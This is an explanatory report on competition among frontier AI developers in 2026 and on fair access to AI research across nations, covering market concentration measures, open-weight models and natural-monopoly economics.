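# Competition in Frontier AI Development and Fair Access to AI Research Across Nations

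## What competition and access to research mean in frontier AI

Frontier artificial intelligence is the part of the AI industry that builds general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Only a few firms do this work, most of them in the United States and China, and everyone else depends to some degree on what those firms choose to sell or publish. This dependence raises the questions of whether several developers can keep competing or one or two will come to dominate, and what would make access to AI research fair between rich and poor countries. These questions are linked because new firms and researchers in poorer countries need many of the same things, above all access to chips and published models. A chip shortage, or a decision by the leading firms to stop publishing, therefore tends to shut out both groups.

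### Models, training and inference

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economic study of the industry, uses the term foundation model for a large AI model that a developer trains on vast amounts of data and then adapts to particular tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which processes and generates text. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

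A language model consists largely of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer splits text into tokens (short pieces, often a word or part of one), runs the model to predict the next token, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After repeating this over an enormous body of text, the developer trains the model further to shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks. All of this training requires compute, meaning chips and time on them, which the developer pays for before the model has any customers.

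Inference is the running of the finished model. Every use adds to its cost, and developers usually charge for it by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets a price of $8 per million tokens the customer sends and $40 per million the model produces, so a 10,000-token document with a 1,000-token summary costs 12 cents. The price has to cover the chips used and, if the firm is to last, some share of the training bill. Training costs the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, which favours large firms. In the extreme case, the result is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could.

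### Open and closed weights

A closed model's parameters stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Anyone may download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines.

People often loosely call such models open source. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds them, reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights. Few releases meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none supplies the account of the training data that the usual definition of open source requires. This matters for science because someone with only the weights can run, inspect and alter the model, but cannot repeat the training or check what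 went into it.

A model's openness also depends on its licence. DeepSeek releases models under the MIT licence, which allows resale and modification. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell inference on the model and exceed $20 million in revenue. Lambert notes that many of these conditions have never come before a court. Revenue thresholds restrict companies much more than university laboratories, so a model can be quite open for research but only partly open for commercial use.

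### The main developers in December 2026

In this report, a developer is a company that trains its own general-purpose models. Thousands of other companies build products on models they did not train. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models, and Amazon's Ergo ranked first among open-weight models from the United States. OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model and Sol as the cheaper model for everyday work.

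| Developer | Country | Current models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed; the older gpt-oss is open |
| Google | United States | Gemini series | Closed; the separate Gemma 4 is open |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open |
| Meta | United States | Muse series | Muse Spark Open is open, with licence conditions |
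| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen series, including Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 | Open, with licence conditions |

The list leaves out some models, such as the Nemotron models trained by the chip designer Nvidia and M3 from the Chinese firm MiniMax. It also covers only what is publicly known, and as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a given level privately before they release anything. Chinese firms account for most of the open-weight activity. Developers elsewhere have built more than 170,000 derived models on Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of a report by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

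### The competitive mechanism

The competitive mechanism is the set of conditions that stop any developer from holding lasting power over price, quality or access. These conditions are entry, rivalry, switching and exit.

Entry means that new developers can start up and become good enough for customers to take them seriously. The fastest entrant in Korinek and Vipra's account is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Seventeen months later, its Grok-2 model ranked among the top three on a leaderboard that scores models by users' votes. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the market was, with the large qualification that entrants had to be "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

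Rivalry is competition among existing firms, and it shows in prices and the pace of improvement. Willison (2026) observed in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra the same as Claude Fable 5.2, and that each model cost 20 percent less than its predecessor. Identical prices can also be a sign that firms have stopped competing, but both prices had just fallen, which makes rivalry the more likely explanation, though not a certain one.

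Rivalry does little for a customer who cannot leave. Switching depends on how alike the products are and on what it costs to move. Likeness is measurable, at least roughly. The leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used converts a gap of *d* points between two models into the probability that users prefer the higher-ranked one's answer:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In November 2024, the top two models were 37 rating points apart, which means the higher-rated one would be expected to win about 55 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The difficulty of switching providers is harder to measure because it depends on things like software written around one firm's system and contracts with one cloud provider. Open weights make switching easier because a customer can take the same model to a different host.

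Competition also depends on failing firms leaving the market, which people tend to overlook. A developer that loses its customers should shrink or close, freeing its engineers and chips for firms that can use them better. If a rich parent company covers its losses, a weak developer can survive for years and keep prices below what an independent rival needs to stay in business. New firms must also enter, or each exit leaves fewer competitors. Mergers count as exits too, because they combine two competitors into one. When a developer of an open-weight model closes, other people still have copies of the model.

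### Few firms, a dominant firm and a closed market

Complaints about concentration in AI conflate three conditions that can occur separately: a market may have few firms, one firm may dominate the others, and new firms may struggle to enter.

A market with few firms can still be highly competitive. Korinek and Vipra describe the leading developers of late 2024 as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of supply. In theory, two firms are enough to produce this result.

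A firm is dominant when it can set its terms without much regard to its competitors. OpenAI came close to this in 2023, when no other model matched GPT-4 and the company took most of the market. Its technical lead was gone within about a year, but customers were slower to move, and OpenAI kept a large advantage in users and revenue.

Contestability is the ease with which a new firm could enter a market and take customers. A credible threat of entry restrains even a firm with no current rivals, because raising its price too far would attract one. In a market where no sixth firm can enter, five established firms can more easily avoid competing with one another, because each knows who its rivals will be. Contestability can fail because entry costs too much, or because of foreclosure, in which a firm uses its control over a necessary input or sales channel to shut rivals out. Aoki (2026), in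 *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, treats these as distinct concerns. They call for different remedies, since a court order cannot make data centres cheaper to build.

How these conditions will combine in AI is still open. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, the market resembles the one for generic medicines. If they are interchangeable but expensive, it resembles the market for crude oil, where a few giants sell the same product. If they are dissimilar and cheap, there are many specialised frontiers. The leading laboratories collect the large profits their investors expect only if models are both dissimilar and expensive. Suppliers of chips and computing capacity do well in all four markets.

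### Measuring concentration

The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. Write each firm's share of the market as a fraction *s*, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

A single firm with the whole market scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Four equal firms would score 2,500.

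Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. A score of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms, and the 2,600 in the example to about 3.8. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain, uses this number to compare very different markets.

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index exceeds 1,800. Ferguson (2025), the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, confirmed in a memorandum to staff, *Merger Guidelines*, that the guidelines remain in effect. The threshold corresponds to about 5.6 equal firms. Equal shares give the lowest possible index for any number of firms, so a market with five or fewer firms always exceeds the threshold. A merger between firms with shares of *a* and *b* percent raises the index by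 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². In a highly concentrated market, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* presumes that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points, but the firms can rebut the presumption.

A high concentration score does not by itself prove market power. Carl Shapiro, an economist whom Akimitsu cites, points out that concentration may rise because efficient firms win customers, which is how competition should work. The score also depends on where the market's boundary is drawn. One study in Akimitsu's review found that concentration in the United States rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. In AI, the score also depends on whether shares are measured by spending, users or tokens. Akimitsu's score for frontier models, about 1,150, is based on usage.

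The index also cannot separate the three conditions described above. A market in which one firm holds 48 percent and 52 others hold 1 percent each scores 2,356, lower than a market of four equal rivals, although most people would worry more about the firm with 48 percent. The formula also does not account for whether a newcomer could enter next year. For this reason, Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission, proposes replacing the single number with a dashboard that measures market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching and access to strategic inputs separately. The weight on each would vary by technology and over time. The dashboard reflects how the industry works more accurately, but it does not give judges a simple threshold to apply, as the index does at 1,800.

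### Using AI and doing AI research

A competitive market could put a good, cheap chatbot on every phone in the world and still leave AI research concentrated in a handful of cities. Using an AI product means sending it requests and receiving its output, while doing AI research means studying how models work, changing them, testing them against one another or building new ones, and publishing results that others can check.

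Mozilla's report gives examples of groups that could not have rented the AI they needed, because no company was selling it. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

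There is no standard list of research inputs, but the sources agree on several. Korinek and Vipra name compute, data and talent as the key inputs for developers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, better datasets. For a researcher outside the leading firms, six things matter: compute, models, data, published methods, trained people and a say in the rules.

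Researchers need compute first, because little else is possible without it. They can buy chips, rent them, or apply for public compute, which is capacity that a government funds and allocates. They also need access to models, both as tools and as objects of study, and the level of access varies. An API lets researchers experiment on a model's behaviour, while open weights let them work on its internals. Access may also depend on who the researcher is. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, but biomedical and cybersecurity researchers must apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields.

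Data includes the text and recordings used in training, and for many languages hardly any exist in usable form. Published methods are the papers, code and records that let one group build on another's work. Lambert's examples include Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that its makers released with data and code so that others could study the effects of scale, and the logbook that Meta's researchers kept while training a model called OPT. Using the data and methods requires trained people, who can emigrate.

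A generous supply of one of these inputs does not make up for the lack of another. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency carried by Guangming Online, presents such models as a way to bridge the "intelligence gap" for less developed nations. This is partly true, because the weights are free to download. But a trillion parameters at one byte each take up a terabyte of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. A university without a cluster of specialised chips has to rent one or settle for a smaller model.

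A say in the rules is the least tangible of the six and is easy to overlook until a rule changes. In October 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reported a proposal by China's commerce ministry to require government approval before developers share frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. A laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka that works with Chinese open weights has a direct interest in how long that approval stays automatic, but it has no part in the decision.

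## How close the rival developers are now

The best AI models are closer in quality than they were two years ago, and more developers have one near the top, but customers have not spread across developers to the same extent. Depending on whether one counts tokens, dollars or visits, the market in the second half of 2026 is as concentrated as one with nearly nine equal firms or one with fewer than two.

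### Ratings on LM Arena

LM Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses the site's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. It covers the eight of the site's 28 categories that were consistently available, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

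Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, the gap to the 20th by 61 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a longer list has more models near the top and one developer can fill several places, so Raman and colleagues also counted developers. The number with a model within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4, and the number within 200 points grew by a factor of 1.4. On this scale, people prefer the leader's answer to that of a model 100 points behind about 64 percent of the time, and to that of a model 200 points behind about 76 percent of the time.

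They also asked whether developers repair their weak points. Each time a developer replaced its flagship model, they compared the improvement in each category with the gap that had separated the old model from its best rival:

improvement = *a* + *b* + *β* × gap + error

Here *a* is a constant for that developer in that category, and *b* is a constant for that category in that quarter. They control for a developer's usual strengths and any general rise in ratings. The estimate of *β* was 0.48, so a gap 10 points wider was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The estimate uses 106 releases and was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. In the paper's theoretical model, followers catch up because the next improvement is easier for a developer that is behind.

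Noise in the ratings could produce a false slope, since a model that scored too low by chance appears both far behind and quick to recover. To test this, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into halves and rated the models separately on each. Noise alone gave a slope of about 0.10, too small to explain the result. A harder problem is that the sample favours survivors, because it includes only developers that replaced their flagship at least four times. A firm that fell behind and gave up therefore does not count against the trend.

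The models still have different strengths, even as rivals have caught up. In 29 of 104 pairings of a developer with a category, the developer's models were either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models did relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and relatively badly in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were better at following instructions. These differences grew at first but have since narrowed. While they last, they give each firm a little more freedom to set its prices than it would have if all the models were the same.

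LM Arena ratings are based on votes for the answer a person liked. They don't measure whether a model could complete a week of programming unattended, and two models that look alike on short questions may differ a good deal on such work. The ratings also omit unreleased models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparing the two leading American laboratories, writes that insiders at both fear what their own unreleased models can do. The leaders' real margin may well be wider than the ratings show.

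### Tokens on OpenRouter

Ratings measure the models available to customers, so researchers often use data from OpenRouter to see which ones customers choose. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Akimitsu calculated a concentration index for frontier models from OpenRouter's figures for 20 July 2026, when the largest provider had 19 percent of usage and every other provider had less than 16 percent. The score was 1,149, the same as for a market of 8.7 equal-sized firms. This is a lower bound because Akimitsu left out the small providers, whose shares OpenRouter reports only as a combined total.

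Usage on the platform has quickly spread across more firms. Raman and colleagues found that the equivalent number of equal-sized firms rose 2.7 times between January 2025 and August 2026. Together the two results imply roughly three equal-sized firms at the start of 2025, although the studies handle the data a little differently. Buyers still mostly use models near the frontier, and those within 150 points of the LM Arena leader accounted for 70 percent of the tokens.

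OpenRouter is about the most favourable place to look for competition, because people use it to change models easily and some let it pick the model for them. A bank that has built its software around one supplier and negotiated a contract with it is less likely to switch, and most of the bank's traffic never passes through a gateway like OpenRouter.

### What companies spend

Corporate spending is far more concentrated. *2026* (2026), a report on companies' use of AI by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic had 55 percent of corporate spending on model APIs in September 2026, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Adding the squares of the market shares gives a concentration index of between 4,067 and 4,092, depending on how the remaining 5 percent is divided. A year earlier the three firms' shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, and the index was between 2,770 and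 about 2,910. The market went from being about as concentrated as one with three and a half equal firms to one with about two and a half.

Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about its report. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American corporate decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a more detailed Chinese newspaper account. Other measures rank the firms differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Of these companies, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic. Those three shares give an index of at least 1,773, less than half of Menlo's. The survey counts all companies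 equally, whatever their size, whereas spending figures give more weight to the heaviest users.

The contrast between OpenRouter and corporate budgets is largely a matter of price. Open-weight models' share of American companies' tokens rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. 岳 gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of the tokens should cost

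(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) = 4.2 percent

of the total, almost exactly the share Menlo found. Which figure to use depends on the question. Revenue matters more for judging who can afford the next model, and tokens for judging how many people have a workable alternative.

Moonshot AI's Kimi receives 61 percent of spending on open models, followed by DeepSeek with 15 percent, Zhipu's GLM with 11, Meta's Llama with 7 and Alibaba's Qwen with 3. These shares give a concentration index of about 4,130. That is less worrying than the same score would be for closed models, because other companies can host Kimi and compete with Moonshot to sell it, as far as its licence allows.

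The two largest laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI, are close in total revenue. Anthropic's annual run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $81 billion by November 2026, according to the company filing reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Without comparable figures for Google and the Chinese developers, these numbers are not enough to calculate an index. Positions can also change quickly. Anthropic took in $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to press reports collected in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026).

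### What consumers use

The consumer market looks the most concentrated. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of the 76 billion sessions on six chatbots' websites and apps in September 2026. No rival reached 10 percent. ChatGPT's share contributes 6,561 to the concentration index, and the other five can add at most about 180. The six do not include Meta's or Microsoft's assistants, so the index for the whole market is probably lower.

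ChatGPT's share may be well below the 81 percent estimate. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that more people were choosing Google's Gemini, although ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users. Both accounts can be right if they count different things. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but nearly all of their sessions are with ChatGPT. The 81 percent estimate uses data from the analytics firm Similarweb, yet Similarweb's own July report described a market that was fragmenting as it grew, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

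Payment records are firmer evidence than visits. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card transactions by 174 million American consumers. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of them paid for at least one of four major AI services. 2.4 percent paid OpenAI and 0.5 percent paid Anthropic, so about five in six paying customers paid OpenAI. Some people pay for two services, so the shares overlap and a concentration index based on them would be misleading.

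Egan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that competition for these customers is strong. Only 20 to 45 percent of a provider's subscribers remain after a year, and switching rises when a major new model appears. In the demand model they fitted to the data, consumers respond strongly to price and care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. A provider with a large share could therefore lose it easily. However, some people who cancel may stop paying for AI altogether rather than switch to a rival. The study also leaves out free users, who are the great majority and may stay with ChatGPT out of habit. Egan and colleagues stress that their conclusion holds only while rivals' models remain similar in quality.

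| What is counted | Date | Largest share | HHI | Equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter (Akimitsu) | July 2026 | 19% | At least 1,149 | At most 8.7 |
| Companies' main agent platform (Marshall) | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33% | At least 1,773 | At most 5.6 |
| Corporate API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067 to 4,092 | About 2.5 |
| Sessions on six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | ChatGPT, 81% | About 6,560 to 6,740 | About 1.5 |

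The American agencies' threshold of 1,800 falls in the middle of this table, so lawyers could accurately cite the OpenRouter figures to defend a merger or the API spending figures to oppose it. The spending figures are closer to what a court would want in a dispute about corporate customers, because they measure what those customers buy.

### Firms and countries

Akimitsu also uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts the frontier models each organisation releases. By that count, the index for developers was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to some 20 equal firms. Grouping the models by the developers' home countries gives an index of about 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu treats it as provisional. The 2025 figure of about 4,100 is more reliable because it covers a full year, in which Chinese organisations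 released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones 68.

Part of this contrast comes from the formula, because grouping firms always raises the index, as a merger does. An industry split evenly between two countries would score 5,000 however many firms each had. Counting releases also gives equal weight to a model that nobody uses and one with a hundred million users. Countries don't set prices, and Moonshot AI has to compete with DeepSeek as well as with OpenAI. The country figure does measure exposure to two governments, either of which could cut off a large part of the world's supply with one export rule.

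Chinese developers' share of the market depends on the measure. They had about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026. Open models received only 4 percent of American companies' spending on models, and Chinese open-weight models received 89 percent of that, or less than 4 percent of the total. A ban on Chinese models would barely affect those companies' spending, but it would force many OpenRouter users to find another supplier. Akimitsu finds that cloud computing is only somewhat more concentrated than models, while several steps of chipmaking are far more concentrated.

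### The industry's case and the fall in prices

The most optimistic reading of the evidence comes from *Generative AI* (CCIA, 2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms. It concludes that vigilance is better than broad regulation before harm is proven. It also reports that the top place on a coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months and that 78 percent of companies use two or more families of models. Both figures are evidence of competition, though two firms taking turns at the top could also produce 13 changes.

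CCIA reports that the combined share of the three largest American developers on one gateway fell from about 72 to 29 percent between June 2025 and June 2026. But Menlo estimates that over nearly the same period, the share of corporate API spending that went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 88 to 95 percent. CCIA is an association arguing against regulation, so it has an obvious reason to quote the gateway figure. The figure is still useful as evidence of what customers do when switching is very easy.

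The industry's case is stronger on prices. A fair comparison over time holds quality fixed by tracking the cost of matching an older model. CCIA cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about 17-fold a year. CCIA also says that a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost roughly $0.40 at the end of 2025, compared with about $20 in late 2022, which is a fall of nearly 4-fold a year. The starting date must be wrong, since OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023, but the price clearly fell. More recently, 岳 reports that the average price of open-model tokens fell by about two-thirds in the year to September 2026, although that average covers a changing mix of models.

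Prices for the newest models have fallen much more slowly, with cuts of 20 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Many sellers offer last year's quality, several of them with open weights, but only two or three offer the best available.

Profit margins are a better test of competition than falling prices, because better chips and algorithms cut costs, and even a monopolist would pass on some of the saving. Tsai collects reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, or, by the company's own adjusted accounting, a profit of $1.6 billion and a margin of about 10 percent. That margin is modest for the firm with the largest share of corporate API spending. Rivals may be holding its prices down, or the company may just be spending what it earns on the next model.

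## How training costs limit the number of developers

A frontier developer has to keep paying to train new models, because its current one loses value as soon as rivals match it. The number of developers therefore depends on how many can afford the next round of training, and some lawyers and economists expect that number to fall, perhaps to one. They compare AI with railways and power grids, where the network is expensive to build but serving one more customer costs little.

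### The natural monopoly argument

In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), written before ChatGPT existed, Narechania concluded that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly those with unusually high development and computing costs and strong network effects. A network effect is the benefit existing users get when more people join.

The argument starts with the pattern of costs. Besides training and inference, Korinek and Vipra count the work of adapting a model to each area of use, which is another fixed cost. Writing *F* for the fixed cost, *c* for the running cost of a unit of output and *Q* for the number of units, the total cost is

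C(*Q*) = *F* + *cQ*

The average cost of a unit, *F*/*Q* + *c*, falls as the developer sells more. This is an economy of scale, and it leads to the formal test for a natural monopoly, which economists call subadditivity:

C(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < C(*Q*₁) + C(*Q*₂)

The inequality means that one firm can produce the whole quantity more cheaply than two firms can produce it in parts. With the cost function above, the left side contains *F* once and the right side contains it twice, so splitting the market between two firms always adds the cost of training a second model. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and answering all the market's queries costs $40 billion. One firm would spend $44 billion, two firms would spend a total of $48 billion, and five firms a total of $60 billion.

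A firm has economies of scope when it can supply two kinds of service for less than two specialists could. The same general-purpose model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so these services share most of its training cost. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, considered economies of scope real but smaller than economies of scale. Economies of scope make entry harder for a newcomer that hopes to start with one speciality, because it may need most of the general training anyway.

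*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), written for the American research institute RAND Corporation, also lists a homogeneous product among its criteria, meaning that customers see the firms' versions as the same thing. AI models meet this condition only in part, because their strengths still differ. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that some customers may keep paying for both Claude and ChatGPT even if one is better or cheaper on average.

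The other condition is that fixed costs are sunk, meaning a firm cannot recover them by leaving the market. Unlike railway track, which is worth little to anyone except a railway, AI chips have many buyers besides frontier developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A developer that owns its chips can therefore recover some money if it gives up, but not what it spent on training, and its old models soon lose most of their value.

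Subadditivity means only that a single firm could serve the market at the lowest cost. It doesn't show whether one firm will win, or whether customers would be better off if it did. In the example above, a second developer raises the industry's costs by 9 percent, which could be worthwhile if competition lowers prices by more. Narechania accepts a version of this point for ordinary software, where duplicating development wastes little compared with duplicating a power grid. In a later interview, which *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly* summarises, Narechania refers to a natural monopoly or a natural oligopoly, a market with room for only a few firms.

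### How many developers a market can support

To work out how many firms can survive, one has to compare their costs with what customers spend. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, analysed this problem in a 1991 book, *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. In the simplest case, the number of firms is

*N* = √(*S*/*F*)

where *S* is customers' total spending in a year and *F* is the fixed cost that each firm pays in that year.

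The formula comes from a model in which identical firms each choose how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers' spending buys all of it. Each firm limits its output because producing more would lower the price. With *N* firms, the share of the price left after running costs is 1/*N*, so the margin is 20 percent with five firms and 10 percent with ten. Each firm's sales are *S*/*N*, which leaves it *S*/*N*² to cover its fixed cost. New firms enter until this amount falls to *F*, and solving *S*/*N*² = *F* for *N* gives the formula.

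If customers spend $100 billion a year and each developer's fixed cost is $4 billion, the market supports five developers. Each sells $20 billion of services and keeps 20 percent after running costs, which exactly covers the fixed cost. With a sixth developer, each would have only $2.8 billion left after running costs, and all six would lose money. If spending then doubles to $200 billion while the fixed cost triples to $12 billion, the formula gives 4.08, so the market supports only four developers. Because an entrant takes sales from the others and cuts their margins, spending must rise fourfold relative to fixed cost for the number of developers to double.

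Several of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. In the model, identical firms sell interchangeable products at the same running cost, customers spend the same total whatever the price, anyone can enter the market, and no firm runs at a loss for long. In practice, AI companies differ a good deal, lower prices can increase use enough to raise total spending, and investors have covered enormous losses. The assumption that firms choose quantities is easier to defend, because developers book chips well in advance and then sell what those chips can produce. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how many developers can cover their costs from revenue, though outside funding can keep more in business for years.

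The result also depends on how hard the firms compete on price. If the margin is some fixed share *m*, then the number of firms that can cover their costs is *mS*/*F*. For the same $100 billion market and $4 billion fixed cost:

| How developers set prices | Margin after running costs | Developers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| All keep prices at twice the running cost | 50% | 12 |
| Each chooses its own output, as in the formula | 20% with five firms | 5 |
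| They undercut one another to a thin margin | 10% | 2 |
| They undercut one another to the running cost | None with two or more firms | 1 |

Tougher price competition therefore supports fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra describe a market in late 2024 that was close to the last row of the table, with prices that barely covered running costs. Fierce competition today is thus poor evidence that the number of developers will not fall. *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found significant structural risks to competition in AI alongside falling prices and real rivalry among language models. In Sutton's framework, those findings are compatible.

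### Fixed costs and market size in 2026

Goldstein and Salib reply that a huge training bill can still be small relative to the market it serves. They estimate that GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train and GPT-5 perhaps $1 billion. They compare the GPT-5 figure with running costs of perhaps $5 billion a year and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. Even if OpenAI's sales had been the whole market, Sutton's formula would allow for three developers, each with a fixed cost of $1 billion.

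Goldstein and Salib use the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the first firm could. The comparison is weaker for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model onto more chips without training it again. A second training run duplicates the fixed cost however large the market is, so one developer can still serve the whole market at a lower total cost than two. But Goldstein and Salib do show that the duplication matters less as the market grows, which is more important for whether rivals can survive.

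Their cost figures are now out of date, though. OpenAI did take in $13.07 billion in 2025, but its costs were $34 billion, according to audited accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mostly to research and growth. But a developer that cuts its research soon falls behind the frontier, so research belongs in the fixed cost, *F*. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu. The price of one successful run therefore leaves out most of the fixed cost, including failed experiments.

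Anthropic's figures show how quickly the comparison can change. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total costs of roughly $9.7 billion. Its revenue was $4.6 billion, so training alone cost 89 cents per dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, training and inference together cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 at the start of 2025, as Parekh reports from the company's prospectus. Goldstein and Salib's argument fits the middle of 2026 much better than the year their figures come from.

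Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would rise faster. For most of 2026, revenue rose faster than compute spending. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of the year and $105 billion by August, equivalent to 7.5-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a market grows 7.5-fold while fixed costs grow fourfold, the number of developers it can support rises by about 37 percent.

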